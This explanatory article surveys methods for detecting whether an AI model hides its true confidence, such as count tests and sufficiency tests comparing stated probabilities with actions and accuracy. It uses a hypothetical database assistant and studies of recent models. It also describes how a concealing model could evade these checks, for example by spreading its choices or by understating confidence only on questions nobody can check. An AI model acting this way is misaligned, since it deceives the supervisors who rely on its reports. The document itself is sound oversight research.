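For each case, the researchers used 16 separate prompts to get three probability judgements and 13 decisions from the model. From some of the answers they inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. This could not work if the answers were unrelated to each other. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95% of the time, while weaker models were much less predictable. In the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

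The researchers also presented the same choice in three ways. It might appear as an instruction to act if the probability is above 20%, a statement that missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm, or a bet that wins 4 points if the event occurs and loses 1 if it doesn't. For an agent that maximises its expected score, all three imply a threshold of 20%. Weaker models applied different thresholds to the three versions and often required a higher probability before betting. These framing effects were largely absent in the strongest models, which also came closest to the thresholds in their instructions.

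Sun and colleagues also used their nine cost tables to compare the probability at which a model's decisions switched with the probability it reported separately after seeing the same table of past cases. The two were close when GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash reasoned before answering. They matched less well in Llama 4 and in Qwen 3.6 without reasoning. The same was true of GPT-5.5 without reasoning, even when the evidence was very simple.

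To find out where GPT-5.5's mismatches came from, the researchers varied what the model could see when it decided:

| What GPT-5.5 saw when deciding | Decisions that fit its reported probability, with reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence only, in a separate conversation | 98.4% | 87.0% |
| The evidence and its own earlier report | 99.8% | 89.9% |
| Its reported probability only | 100% | 87.7% |

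With reasoning, the model never misapplied a probability it was shown in isolation, so the 1.6% mismatch rate in separate conversations probably arose because it acted on a slightly different probability from the one it had reported. Without reasoning, it made about as many mistakes when it was shown the probability as when it wasn't, which suggests that it had trouble weighing the costs.

### Beliefs that shift during reasoning

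A model's belief can change between two conversations because it reasons differently in each. For 30 cases in each domain, Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case five times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. On average, about half of the variation in a model's answers about a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Predictions of a model's decisions were also generally better when the reported probability and the decision followed the same piece of reasoning.

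This could explain some apparent understatements without any misreporting. The database assistant might report 60% in one conversation, then reason its way to 85% in another, where it writes the script. Both figures could be sincere. A supervisor comparing a report with an action should therefore obtain both after the same reasoning.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked how a model's choice of move changed as it reasoned. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, navigate a small text maze where it had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning and forced a choice to see which move it favoured at each point. The probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The favoured move changed six times on average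 before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning.

The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs about its situation from its internal activity, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. They then calculated how much less value each move had than the best move given those beliefs. Over 3,194 decisions, the average loss was 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it reasoned. These figures are uncertain because the inferred values correctly predicted only 29% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45% afterwards. Guessing among four moves would be correct 25% of the time.

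In three cases from the same study, the model walked into a wall although, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. This is a failure of competence, because the model did not use the information when it moved. Concealment would not explain it, since the model reported the same information when asked.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the age of the models. Pal and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, while the close matches between reported confidence and decisions come mainly from newer ones such as GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. But age can't explain all of it, because GPT-4o often bet against its measured confidence, while its abstentions followed its confidence fairly well.

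The studies also measure different things, so the same behaviour can score perfectly on ranking and poorly on policy consistency. Suppose a model states confidences of 35%, 55%, 75% and 95% on four questions and answers all but the first. Its ranking is perfect because it is more confident on every question it answers than on the one it declines. At a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, it should answer only when its confidence is above 50%, so all four decisions are correct. At a penalty of 10, the threshold rises to 91% and only two decisions are correct. At a penalty of 100, it should answer none of the questions, so only one decision is correct and its policy consistency is 25%.

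Phase 2 of the abstention experiment and Smolin and Wilder's main analysis both mainly tested ranking. Smolin and Wilder fitted a separate threshold to each prompt, so a model could be highly predictable while applying the wrong thresholds. Wang and colleagues tested exact thresholds, which were between 91% and 99% at high penalties. The newer studies used lower thresholds, 5% to 33% in Smolin and Wilder's and 10% to 90% in Sun and colleagues'. The newest models' good results therefore don't show that they would abstain when an error is 100 times as bad as a success is good.

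The prompt also affects how closely models act on their confidence. The phase 2 prompt stated no payoffs but urged caution, and GPT-4o abstained on more than half the questions. The prompt used by Wang and colleagues stated the payoffs but asked for the model's "best answer", which encourages answering. The model also had to work out that a penalty of 10 implies a confidence threshold of 91%. Stating the threshold removes that step, but GPT-4o and Gemma still followed explicit thresholds only loosely. The strongest models in Smolin and Wilder's study came close to the right thresholds even when the prompt gave only costs or betting odds.

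### How much suspicion a mismatch deserves

These experiments gave the models no obvious reason to hide what they knew. If none of them did, the rate of mismatches shows how often an honest model acts against its stated or measured confidence. As with skipped checks, the likelihood ratio for a single mismatch is then at most 1 divided by that rate. Starting from a 5% suspicion of concealment, one mismatch has these effects:

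| Setting | Mismatches among honest models | Highest likelihood ratio | Suspicion after one mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| High penalties on Humanity's Last Exam, least consistent model | 88% | 1.1 | 6% |
| High penalties on Humanity's Last Exam, most consistent model | 38% | 2.6 | 12% |
| Forecasting bets, most consistent result | at least 21% | 4.8 | 20% |
| Stated costs, GPT-5.5 without reasoning | 13% | 7.7 | 29% |
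| Stated costs, GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 1.6% | 62.5 | 77% |

In most of these settings, a risky answer or a bet that doesn't match a model's stated confidence is weak evidence of concealment, because models often fail to use the confidence they report. A skipped search is also weak evidence, because searches only loosely followed confidence in the trivia test.

The last row shows that this may change as models improve. When a model nearly always acts on the probability it reports, an exception needs an explanation. But the 1.6% comes from a task in which the prompt supplied all the evidence and stated every cost. An engineer who asks for a migration script does neither, so the database assistant could misjudge how much harm a failure would do, or change its credence while writing the script. Mismatches would probably be more common among honest assistants in that setting, so a single one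 would be less suspicious.

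## Comparing downstream accuracy with stated confidence across many items

It takes many scripts to show whether a report of 60% was too low. Suppose the database assistant reports 60% for each of 200 unrelated servers and then targets the right version on 150 of them. Its choices were right 75% of the time, far more often than its reports implied. Unlike a skipped check, this evidence doesn't depend on how the assistant weighs effort against failure.

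### The procedure

A supervisor can run the comparison in five steps:

1. Choose the items, and decide how many there will be, before seeing any reports.
2. For each server, ask the assistant how likely each version is and record the numbers.
3. Set a task that forces a choice, such as writing a script for exactly one version, with no chance to query the server or decline. Every wrong choice should do the same harm.
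4. Mark the choice as right if the script targets the version that the server runs.
5. Compare the number of right choices with the number that the stated confidences predict.

Under the conditions in the third step, the most likely version is the best choice at any level of confidence. If the assistant could decline, it might act only on the servers it was surest of, and the score would not measure its accuracy on the others.

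In the fourth step, the supervisor should score whether the assistant chose the right version, not whether the script runs, because a script for the right version can still contain a bug. If one script in ten failed for unrelated reasons, an assistant that chose the right version 67% of the time would score about 60%, and its stated confidence of 60% would wrongly look accurate.

### The count test

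An honest, calibrated assistant that reports 60% on 200 independent items should get about 120 right. Luck moves the count up or down, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 6.9.

A score of 126 is 0.9 standard deviations above the expected score, and an honest assistant would do at least that well about one time in five. A score of 150 is 4.3 standard deviations above it, which would happen by luck less than once in 100,000 tests. A supervisor who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm should treat a score of 132 or more as a sign that the reported confidence was too low.

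Reports usually differ from item to item. If p is the confidence that the assistant stated in the version it then targeted, the test statistic is

z = (number right − sum of p) / √(sum of p(1 − p)).

The denominator is the standard deviation of the number of correct answers, because the variances of independent outcomes add. For an assistant that reports 30% on 40 items, 60% on 100 and 90% on 60, the sum of p is 12 + 60 + 54 = 126 and the sum of p(1 − p) is 8.4 + 24 + 5.4 = 37.8, so the standard deviation is 6.1. If the assistant gets 141 right, z is 2.4, and an honest assistant would score that high about 1% of the time. The *accuracy gap*, which is downstream accuracy minus average stated confidence, is 70.5% − 63% = 7.5 percentage points.

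Treating all 200 items as if the assistant had reported the average of 63% would inflate the standard deviation to 6.8 and lower z to 2.2, because outcomes on the items at 90% are more predictable than that average implies.

How many items the supervisor needs depends on the size of the gap. To detect a true accuracy of a behind a stated confidence of p, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real gap, the approximate number is

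n = [(1.645 √(p(1 − p)) + 0.842 √(a(1 − a))) / (a − p)]².

For a stated confidence of 60%, this gives:

| True accuracy | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 65% | about 580 |
| 70% | about 140 |
| 75% | about 61 |

Halving the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy roughly quadruples the number of items needed to detect it. Very large gaps need only a few items, though the formula is less exact there. For example, an honest assistant that reports 60% confidence gets six out of six items right only 4.7% of the time, while a concealer with a true accuracy of 97% does so 83% of the time.

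A large test can also detect gaps that don't matter. With 10,000 items, a gap of 1.5 points is three standard deviations from zero. An assistant would produce that gap just by rounding 61.5% to 60%. The supervisor should look at the size of the gap as well as z. For 150 right out of 200, the gap is 15 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points.

The supervisor also has to stick to the planned number of items. Someone who recalculates z after every item and stops as soon as it passes the 5% mark will eventually accuse almost every honest assistant. A running likelihood ratio avoids this problem. To compare a true accuracy of 75% with the stated 60%, the supervisor starts at 1, multiplies by 0.75/0.6 = 1.25 for each right choice, and multiplies by 0.25/0.4 = 0.625 for each wrong one. The chance that an honest assistant's total ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the supervisor can stop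 whenever it does. An assistant that is right 75% of the time reaches 20 after roughly 60 items on average.

### What the direction of the gap suggests

When downstream accuracy is higher than stated confidence across many items, the assistant seems to have used knowledge in its choices that it left out of its reports. The difference doesn't show whether it did so on purpose. When accuracy is lower than stated confidence, the assistant was overconfident.

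Large negative gaps, where stated confidence exceeds accuracy, are common. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models answered 16 to 29% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice test, and their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points higher than their accuracy. The paper recommends reporting signed differences alongside the usual calibration error, which averages the size of the differences but ignores their direction. A calibration error of 0.15 could come from an overconfident model or an underconfident one.

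Overconfidence can also mask concealment. Suppose an assistant habitually claims 80% confidence in answers that it gets right 60% of the time. On one sensitive topic, it also claims 80% but is right 80% of the time. Its accuracy minus its stated confidence is zero on that topic, compared with its usual −20 points. A supervisor who also tests ordinary topics will notice this difference but will still need to explain it, because the assistant may simply be better calibrated on the sensitive topic.

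### Agents that spread their choices

The count test assumes that the assistant targets the version it thinks most likely. If it instead chose versions in proportion to its credences of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, it would be right only 42% of the time, as calculated earlier. An honest assistant would then seem overconfident by 18 percentage points.

Spreading choices across versions can also hide a real gap between credence and stated confidence. Suppose an agent has a credence of 76% in version 14 and 8% in each of the three others. If it always targeted version 14, it would be right 76% of the time. If it chose in proportion to its credences, it would be right about 60% of the time (0.76² + 3 × 0.08²). It could then report 60% and pass the count test while understating its credence by 16 points.

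People often spread their choices this way, but current language models mostly don't, even when told to. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, asked six models to choose between two letters with given probabilities. When the probabilities were unequal, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the more likely letter every time. GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, whereas following the instruction would have produced about 166. All three came close to 166 when given a tool that supplied random numbers.

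Foster gave the models their probabilities, so the result may not carry over to the models' own uncertainty. The result also depends on whether the model reasons before answering. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a small open model, chose the less likely letter in only 46 of 3,840 replies when it reasoned first, but in 1,450 when it answered immediately. A language model normally picks each word at random from a probability distribution, so a one-word answer can be a random draw from its credences. The supervisor can counter this by running each task several times in separate conversations and scoring the version that the assistant targets most often.

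The conversations should also be separate because a model that sees its earlier choices may try to balance them, as some of Foster's models did. When told to choose a letter with a probability of one third, Gemma 4 31B chose it exactly three times out of ten in 44 of 48 sequences, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Similarly, an assistant that had just written several scripts for version 14 might write one for version 15 to balance them.

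The order of the options also matters when the agent finds them about equally likely. At even odds, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a given letter in 35% of replies when the prompt listed it first and in 67% when it came second. The supervisor should therefore shuffle the order of the versions in the prompt.

### Knowledge gained between the report and the action

An assistant may know more when it writes the script than when it gave its report, for example because it has since opened a configuration file that names the version. Its script will then be right more often than its report predicted, even though it concealed nothing. The supervisor can prevent this by providing the same files at both stages, or detect it from a log of what the assistant opened.

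Reasoning can have the same effect without any new information. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the source text up to the point where the fact appeared. The most capable models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33% of the facts without reasoning. With reasoning, models recalled 40 to 65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly.

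The same experiment suggests that a task can help a model recall a fact, since models recalled facts best in contexts that resembled the original text. A migration script full of settings and file names may resemble the documents from which a model learned a fact about the software, while a bare question about the version does not. An honest assistant could therefore get the fact right in the script even if it was unsure when asked directly.

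Producing even meaningless text before answering can make a model more accurate. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Compared with answering at once, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. If a calibrated assistant reported 45.7% confidence before such a pause and was right 55.4% of the time after it, its score on 200 items would be 2.8 standard deviations above what its stated confidence predicted. It would fail the count test despite being honest.

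Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) point out in *CALIBER* that a model asked for its confidence before it reasons can only estimate how often it would solve such a problem, while a model asked after it answers can estimate whether that particular answer is right. They compare the early estimate with the model's success rate over several attempts at the same problem, and the later one with whether the single answer was correct. They trained a small model to give both estimates. On questions unlike those in its training, it raised its confidence after answering by an average of 5.0 points when its answer was right and lowered it by 3.6 points when it was wrong.

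If the supervisor mixes the two kinds of estimate, an honest agent can show a gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy. An agent that chooses in proportion to its credences might correctly predict that its next answer has a 42% chance of being right. If the supervisor scores the version the agent chooses most often over many runs, that version will be right 60% of the time. Asking for a probability for each version, as in the second step of the procedure, avoids the confusion.

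The simplest remedy is to ask the assistant for its confidence again immediately after it chooses, and to use that report in the formula. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared reports from before and after answering in GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models. The later reports were generally better calibrated, though the improvements were mostly modest, and they were clearer in mathematics than in factual recall. If the gap disappears when the supervisor uses the later report, the assistant probably worked something out between the two reports, but if the gap remains, the delay was not the cause.

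### Turning words into numbers

Assistants often say "possible" or "likely" instead of giving a number, so the supervisor has to convert the word into a probability. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what probability each of 11 expressions stands for. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do but generally gave them higher values. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people in earlier studies put at 37%.

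A difference of this size can create an apparent gap between accuracy and stated confidence where none exists. Suppose an assistant uses "possible" to mean 51%, applies it to 200 claims, and is right about 102 of them. A supervisor who reads "possible" as 37% would expect only 74 to be right, with a standard deviation of 6.8, so the assistant's score would look 4.1 standard deviations too high. If the supervisor instead read the word as a higher number than the assistant meant, the misreading would hide a real gap.

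Some models use confidence words too inconsistently for any translation into numbers to work. Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a word that described it, and then separately asked what number the word stood for. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 27.7 points for Llama 3 8B, which is worse than the 25-point average error a model would get by always answering 50.

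A supervisor could instead work out what each word means for a particular model. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compiled a table of 115 expressions with the probabilities that people attach to them. They then fitted new probabilities for each model, choosing those that best predicted whether its answers were correct. These predicted errors better than the human values.

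In the count test, setting the numerical value of each confidence word from the assistant's accuracy on the test items would hide any gap between accuracy and stated confidence. If a concealer says "possible" about claims that it gets right 90% of the time, the fitted value of "possible" will be about 90%. The supervisor can instead fit the values on ordinary topics, where the assistant has no reason to hide anything, and then apply them to the test items, but it is easier to ask the assistant for numbers from the start.

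### Items that stand or fall together

The formula for z holds only if the items are independent. Suppose the 200 servers belong to 20 companies, and each company runs the same version on all ten of its servers. An assistant that is right about one server is right about all ten. The expected score is still 120, but the standard deviation is 10 × √(20 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 21.9 instead of 6.9. A score of 150 is only 1.4 standard deviations above the expected score, which is not remarkable.

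Partial dependence also increases the variance, by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ for groups of m items in which any two outcomes have a correlation of ρ (rho). With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8 and the standard deviation is 11.6. A score of 150 is then 2.6 standard deviations too high, which is still suspicious but much weaker evidence than the 4.3 under independence. Using one server from each company restores independence but leaves only 20 items.

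Repeated runs of the same question don't count as extra items. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026), two models answered 100 trivia questions, and the researchers then generated three more answers to each. All three extra answers repeated the mistake in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. A model that holds a misconception will repeat it in fresh conversations, and it will also repeat a lucky guess if it always guesses the same way.

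An evaluator can also keep dependent items by telling the assistant each outcome before its next report. An honest assistant will then account for what that outcome reveals. For example, after hearing that a company's first server runs version 14, it should report nearly 100% for the second. The formula for z then works for large samples even when the items depend on each other. However, the assistant also learns how well it is doing, and a concealer could use this to adjust its reports.

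### Items chosen because the report was low

If a supervisor worried about concealment looks only at the items on which the assistant professed the most doubt, random error in the assistant's reports will produce a gap between accuracy and stated confidence even if the assistant is honest.

Models' reports of their confidence contain some error from the wording of the question. Meyer and colleagues kept the models' answers fixed and asked about them again in equivalent words. The stated confidence changed by an average of 4.3 to 8.4 points, and it crossed an 80% threshold for 4 to 9% of the answers.

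To see the effect, suppose that an honest assistant has a credence of 60% on 200 servers and 80% on another 200, and is right that often. Each of its reports misses its credence by 10 points, with equal chances of being too low or too high:

| Report | Items | Share right | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 60% | +10 points |
| 70% | 200 | 70% | 0 |
| 90% | 100 | 80% | −10 points |

Over all 400 items, the average report and the accuracy are both 70%. But a supervisor who tests only the 100 items with a report of 50% would predict 50 right answers and find 60, which is two standard deviations more than expected. These items have low reports partly because the error happened to push them down. This is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of cases that are extreme on one imperfect measure to be less extreme on another.

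Psychologists have argued about the same effect in research on unconscious perception. In many studies, researchers measure how well people perform a task and how aware they are of the information that would help them, then keep only the people who seem unaware. If this group still performs above chance, the researchers conclude that its knowledge is unconscious.

Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, showed what can go wrong by simulating 200 participants. Each participant's performance and awareness both depended on a single amount of knowledge, apart from random error in each measure. Unconscious knowledge was impossible, because a participant without knowledge would on average score zero on both. The two measures correlated at 0.28, and mean performance was 101. Shanks then selected the participants whose measured awareness was zero or less. Most of them had some awareness that random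 error had hidden, but because their mean performance was 64 (95% confidence interval 43 to 85), they seemed to know a great deal without being aware of it.

Shanks's most extreme example is an awareness test no better than a coin toss. The people it labels "unaware" would perform as well as everyone else. Similarly, a model that expressed doubt at random would be right as often when it said it was unsure as when it didn't.

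Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin (2021), in *Regression to the Mean Does Not Explain Away Nonconscious Processing*, accepted that regression to the mean occurs but argued that Shanks had overestimated it. They did not consider it a major concern when the awareness test is reliable and its scores don't correlate with performance. They warned that too much suspicion would lead researchers to reject real unconscious effects.

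Rothkirch, Shanks and Hesselmann (2022), in *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection*, replied that Sklar and colleagues had misplaced the error. Selecting people by measured awareness doesn't distort their performance scores. It distorts the awareness scores, which come out too low, and this happens whether or not awareness correlates with performance. What matters is the *reliability* of the awareness test, the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences. The selected group's true average is

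group average − reliability × (group average − selected group's measured average).

In the server example, half the variation in the reports is real, so the reliability is 0.5. The formula gives 70 − 0.5 × (70 − 50) = 60, which is the assistant's true credence on the selected items.

Both sides agree that the effect is negligible when the test is reliable, so they disagree largely about how often tests are reliable. Rothkirch and colleagues list awareness tests whose reliability is often below 0.5. Leganes-Fonteneau, Scott and colleagues (2021, *Avoiding pitfalls*) classified people as unaware only when there was positive evidence that they lacked the knowledge, not merely when the test failed to detect it. Their data showed no regression to the mean under this classification, but did under the usual one. They concluded that researchers have to assess the problem study by study.

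For language models, the size of the effect depends on how much the items differ. If the errors follow a bell curve, Meyer and colleagues' average change of 8.4 points implies that the error in a single report has a standard deviation of about 7 points. When credences have a standard deviation of 20 points, reliability is about 0.88, and reports 20 points below average are too low by about 2 points. When credences have a standard deviation of 5 points, reliability falls to about 0.31, and reports 10 points below average are too low by about 7. A supervisor who picks the most doubtful items from a set of similar questions is therefore much more likely to find a false gap. These figures come from questions with fixed answers, and reports may vary more when the model has to produce a new answer each time.

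The supervisor can correct this by picking the items with low first reports, asking about them again in a fresh conversation, and using only the second reports in the formula. In the server example, half of the second reports on the 100 selected items would be 50% and half would be 70%. Their average of 60% matches the assistant's accuracy, so the false gap disappears.

Measuring confidence a second time works only if the second report's error is independent of the first's. If a certain wording makes the assistant report too little confidence, repeating that wording will repeat the error, so the second question should be worded differently. If the assistant reports too little confidence on a topic in every wording, the gap between its accuracy and its stated confidence will remain, as it should. Repeating the measurement is easier with models than with people, because a model in a new conversation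 doesn't remember its first answer.

### Where the right answers come from

The count test requires the supervisor to know which choices were right. Mistakes in the answer key usually make a gap look smaller, because right choices get marked wrong. If the key is wrong on 5% of the items, an assistant with a true accuracy of 75% will score about 71%. Published tests contain such mistakes, and Meyer and colleagues had to correct for them in their trivia questions.

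A harder problem is that people sometimes cannot judge the truth at all, because the model knows more than they do or nobody knows the answer yet. Three kinds of items make it possible to work around this problem.

The tester can create the facts being tested, for example by setting up 200 servers, choosing each one's version at random from the four, and controlling every clue the assistant sees. An assistant with no clues should be right on about 50 servers, with a standard deviation of 6.1, so the tester can check even a bare "I have no idea", as with the three-digit access code. The tester can also supply a note that names the right version 60% of the time. An honest assistant that knows how reliable the note is should then report 60% confidence, and accuracy well above 60% would mean that it had another source of information.

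Tests that use planted facts don't show what a model learned during its ordinary training, which is often what a supervisor most wants to know about. Cywiński and colleagues' experiment with the user's gender has the same limit. A model may also recognise an artificial set-up and behave differently in it.

The tester can instead ask about events that haven't happened yet and wait, as with the forecasting questions on which Pal and colleagues had models bet. Nobody has to know the answers in advance, and the model can't have memorised them. But many forecasts depend on the same few developments, so 200 questions about next year's economy may amount to far fewer independent items. A newer model may also replace the one under test before the answers arrive. Such questions show whether a model understates its ability to predict, but not whether it hides facts it already knows. The tester also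 can't use events too distant to wait for.

Finally, the tester can use tasks whose success people can check without knowing the underlying fact. A supervisor who doesn't know which code opens a lock can still see whether it opens. Someone who can't judge whether a mathematical claim is true can have a computer check the agent's proof. The task has to allow only one attempt, because an agent that can try every code will succeed without knowing any of them. A failure is ambiguous, since the agent may have known the fact and carried out the task badly.

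Observable tasks can't test a model's confidence about facts that no safe and practical task depends on. For example, a supervisor may want to know whether a model expects its own plan to cause harm years from now, or whether it would behave differently if nobody were watching. The supervisor has to assume that the gap between accuracy and stated confidence on such questions is similar to the gap on items that can be checked. A model that understated its confidence only on questions whose answers people couldn't find out would pass every version of the count test.

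## Actions that reveal information the stated confidence leaves out

The count test compares totals, so an agent can pass it while knowing far more about some items than others. Suppose the database assistant reports 60% confidence on all 200 servers. For 100 of them, it writes a script without a fallback, and the version it targets is right 95 times. For the other 100, it adds a fallback, such as a backup taken before the migration, and the version is right only 25 times. The assistant is right on 120 of the 200 servers, or 60%, so the accuracy gap is zero and the reports are perfectly calibrated.

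Yet the assistant acted as if it could tell the two groups apart. If its credence had been 60% on every server, it would have had no way to choose which scripts to protect, and about 60 answers in each group should have been right. A split of 95 and 25 is ten standard deviations away from that. If the four versions are equally common, guessing would get about 25 out of 100 right. The assistant therefore seems to have been nearly certain on half of the servers and ignorant on the other half, which it could have conveyed by reporting 95% and 25%.

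Anyone who can see which servers have fallbacks can make more accurate forecasts than the assistant reports. As in the count test, forecasts are scored on whether the version was right, not on whether the migration succeeded. Predicting 60% for every server gives an average Brier score of 0.24. Predicting 95% where there is no fallback and 25% where there is one gives 0.1175, which is 51% lower. This percentage is a convenient measure of how much information the reports leave out.

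### The sufficiency test

Yamin and colleagues developed a general test for omissions of this kind. It rests on the idea that an agent's credence in a claim sums up everything the agent knows about whether the claim is true. Among items with the same credence, the agent's actions should therefore carry no further information about the truth. In symbols, let θ (theta) be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, let b be the agent's credence, and let a be its action. The condition is

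a ⊥ θ | b,

which means that a and θ are independent once b is known. Statisticians call a quantity with this property a *sufficient statistic*, which gives the test its name.

The proof takes four steps:

1. The agent sees some evidence, forms a credence b, and takes action a with a probability that depends on the evidence only through b. Call this probability q(b).
2. Among the items where the credence is b and the claim is true, the probability of a is q(b) on every item, so it is also q(b) on average.
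3. The same holds for the items where the credence is b and the claim is false.
4. The action is therefore equally likely whether the claim is true or false. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so seeing it does not change the probability that the claim is true.

If the agent reports its actual credence, we can replace b with the report throughout. So if the agent's actions still predict the truth among items with the same report, the agent acted on a different credence from the one it reported.

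The proof holds whatever the agent wants. A bold assistant might add a fallback only when its credence is below 50%, and a cautious one whenever it is below 99%. Either assistant treats all servers at 60% alike, so its fallbacks don't reveal which of those guesses are right. An assistant that wanted its migrations to fail would also meet the condition. The agent may also choose partly at random or favor a habitual action, as long as these influences are unrelated to the truth. Yamin and colleagues show that the result also covers agents who distort probabilities and weigh losses more heavily than gains, as people do according to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky.

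The proof requires that the agent's preferences stay the same from item to item. Otherwise the test would be uninformative, because one could explain any behaviour by supposing that the agent preferred whatever it did in each case.

The sufficiency test and the count test detect different faults. This table shows four assistants that report 60% on every item and add a fallback to half of their scripts:

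| Right without a fallback | Right with a fallback | Count test | Sufficiency test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | passes | passes |
| 95% | 25% | passes | fails |
| 95% | 95% | fails | passes |
| 95% | 65% | fails | fails |

If the true rates are 70% and 50%, a supervisor who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm needs about 150 items, half with a fallback and half without, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

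### Choices that shift with belief

The second condition of Yamin and colleagues is that an agent's choices should shift systematically as its belief shifts. With two possible actions, this means the agent should take the action that suits a true claim more often when it thinks the claim is more likely to be true.

With three or more actions the condition is less obvious. Suppose a failed migration does four times as much harm as a success does good, and a backup takes an effort of 0.1 but reduces the loss from failure from 4 to 1:

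| Action | Worth if the version is right | Worth if it is wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run without a backup | 1 | −4 | 5 |
| Run with a backup | 0.9 | −1.1 | 2 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A sensible assistant declines when its credence is below 55%, runs with a backup between 55% and about 97%, and runs without one above that. As credence rises, the average of the last column over the agent's choices must never fall. Here it rises from 0 to 2 to 5. We can't require the frequency of each action to move in a single direction, because backups become more common and then less common.

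To see why this holds in general, compare the agent's behaviour at a credence p and at a higher credence p′. At p, the agent does at least as well with its own mix of actions as with the mix it uses at p′, and at p′ the reverse is true. Adding these two inequalities cancels everything except

(p′ − p)(D′ − D) ≥ 0,

where D and D′ are the average differences at the two credences. Since p′ is larger than p, D′ cannot be smaller than D.

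A researcher who doesn't know the agent's values can still apply this condition. The researcher groups the items by reported probability and looks for a set of differences that makes the average rise from each group to the next. If no such set exists, no fixed preferences can explain the choices.

Yamin and colleagues also prove that the two conditions are exhaustive. If the data meet both, an agent that really held the reported beliefs could have produced exactly the same reports, actions and outcomes. The data then can't prove the reports false without assumptions about the agent's values or a look at its internal workings.

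A model's actions can also change while its belief stays the same. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 models questions such as whether a price would be higher in two weeks, which is close to a coin toss. The models could answer with a probability, search the web or decline. They answered 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question and 54.0% when they also saw a professional-looking panel of market indicators, although their stated probabilities barely changed. In a related experiment, a panel of invented figures had about the same effect as a genuine one.

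If an uninformative panel makes an agent act more boldly, the sufficiency test should not indicate hidden confidence, because it compares actions with the truth and the added boldness does not predict where the price will go. A supervisor who saw only the bolder actions might still suspect hidden confidence.

### Results from medical diagnosis

Yamin and colleagues ran both tests on four medical questions: whether a patient has structural heart disease, whether someone has diabetes or prediabetes, whether a child has a fever, and whether a crying infant has colic. The heart data came from hospital records and the diabetes data from a US health survey. The fever and colic data came from probability models that a paediatric specialist built. The researchers gave 200 cases for each question, five times each, to DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning settings.

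In one conversation, the model read a short description of the patient and stated the probability of the condition. In another, it read the same description, said whether it could make a decision, and gave the diagnosis it would choose if it had to. The researchers classified these answers as one of three actions: diagnosing the condition, ruling it out, or deferring.

They first estimated the *conditional mutual information* between action and diagnosis, which is zero if the action adds nothing to the stated probability. It was above zero in all 16 combinations of model and setting, so every model failed the test everywhere. This shows that the reports left something out but not whether the omission matters in practice. The researchers therefore also trained a program to predict the true diagnosis, first from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the action together.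 The table shows how much the action reduced the average squared error:

| Model | Heart disease | Colic | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9% | 6.9% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4% | −3.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4% | 6.3% | −0.1% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6% | 11.1% | 5.0% | 30.1% | 15.2% |

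The reduction was clearly above zero in eight of the 16 combinations, including all four for heart disease. A negative figure means the action made the predictions slightly worse.

The discrepancies are small on average for the strongest models, as Yamin and colleagues conclude, but even a reduction of 5% is not trivial. In the server example, it would correspond to an assistant that always states 60% confidence but is right 71% of the time without a fallback and 49% of the time with one. The discrepancies also vary widely between settings. In the heart disease setting, even GPT-5 with high reasoning left out about twice as much information as it did on average, and DeepSeek R1 left out more than Llama did.

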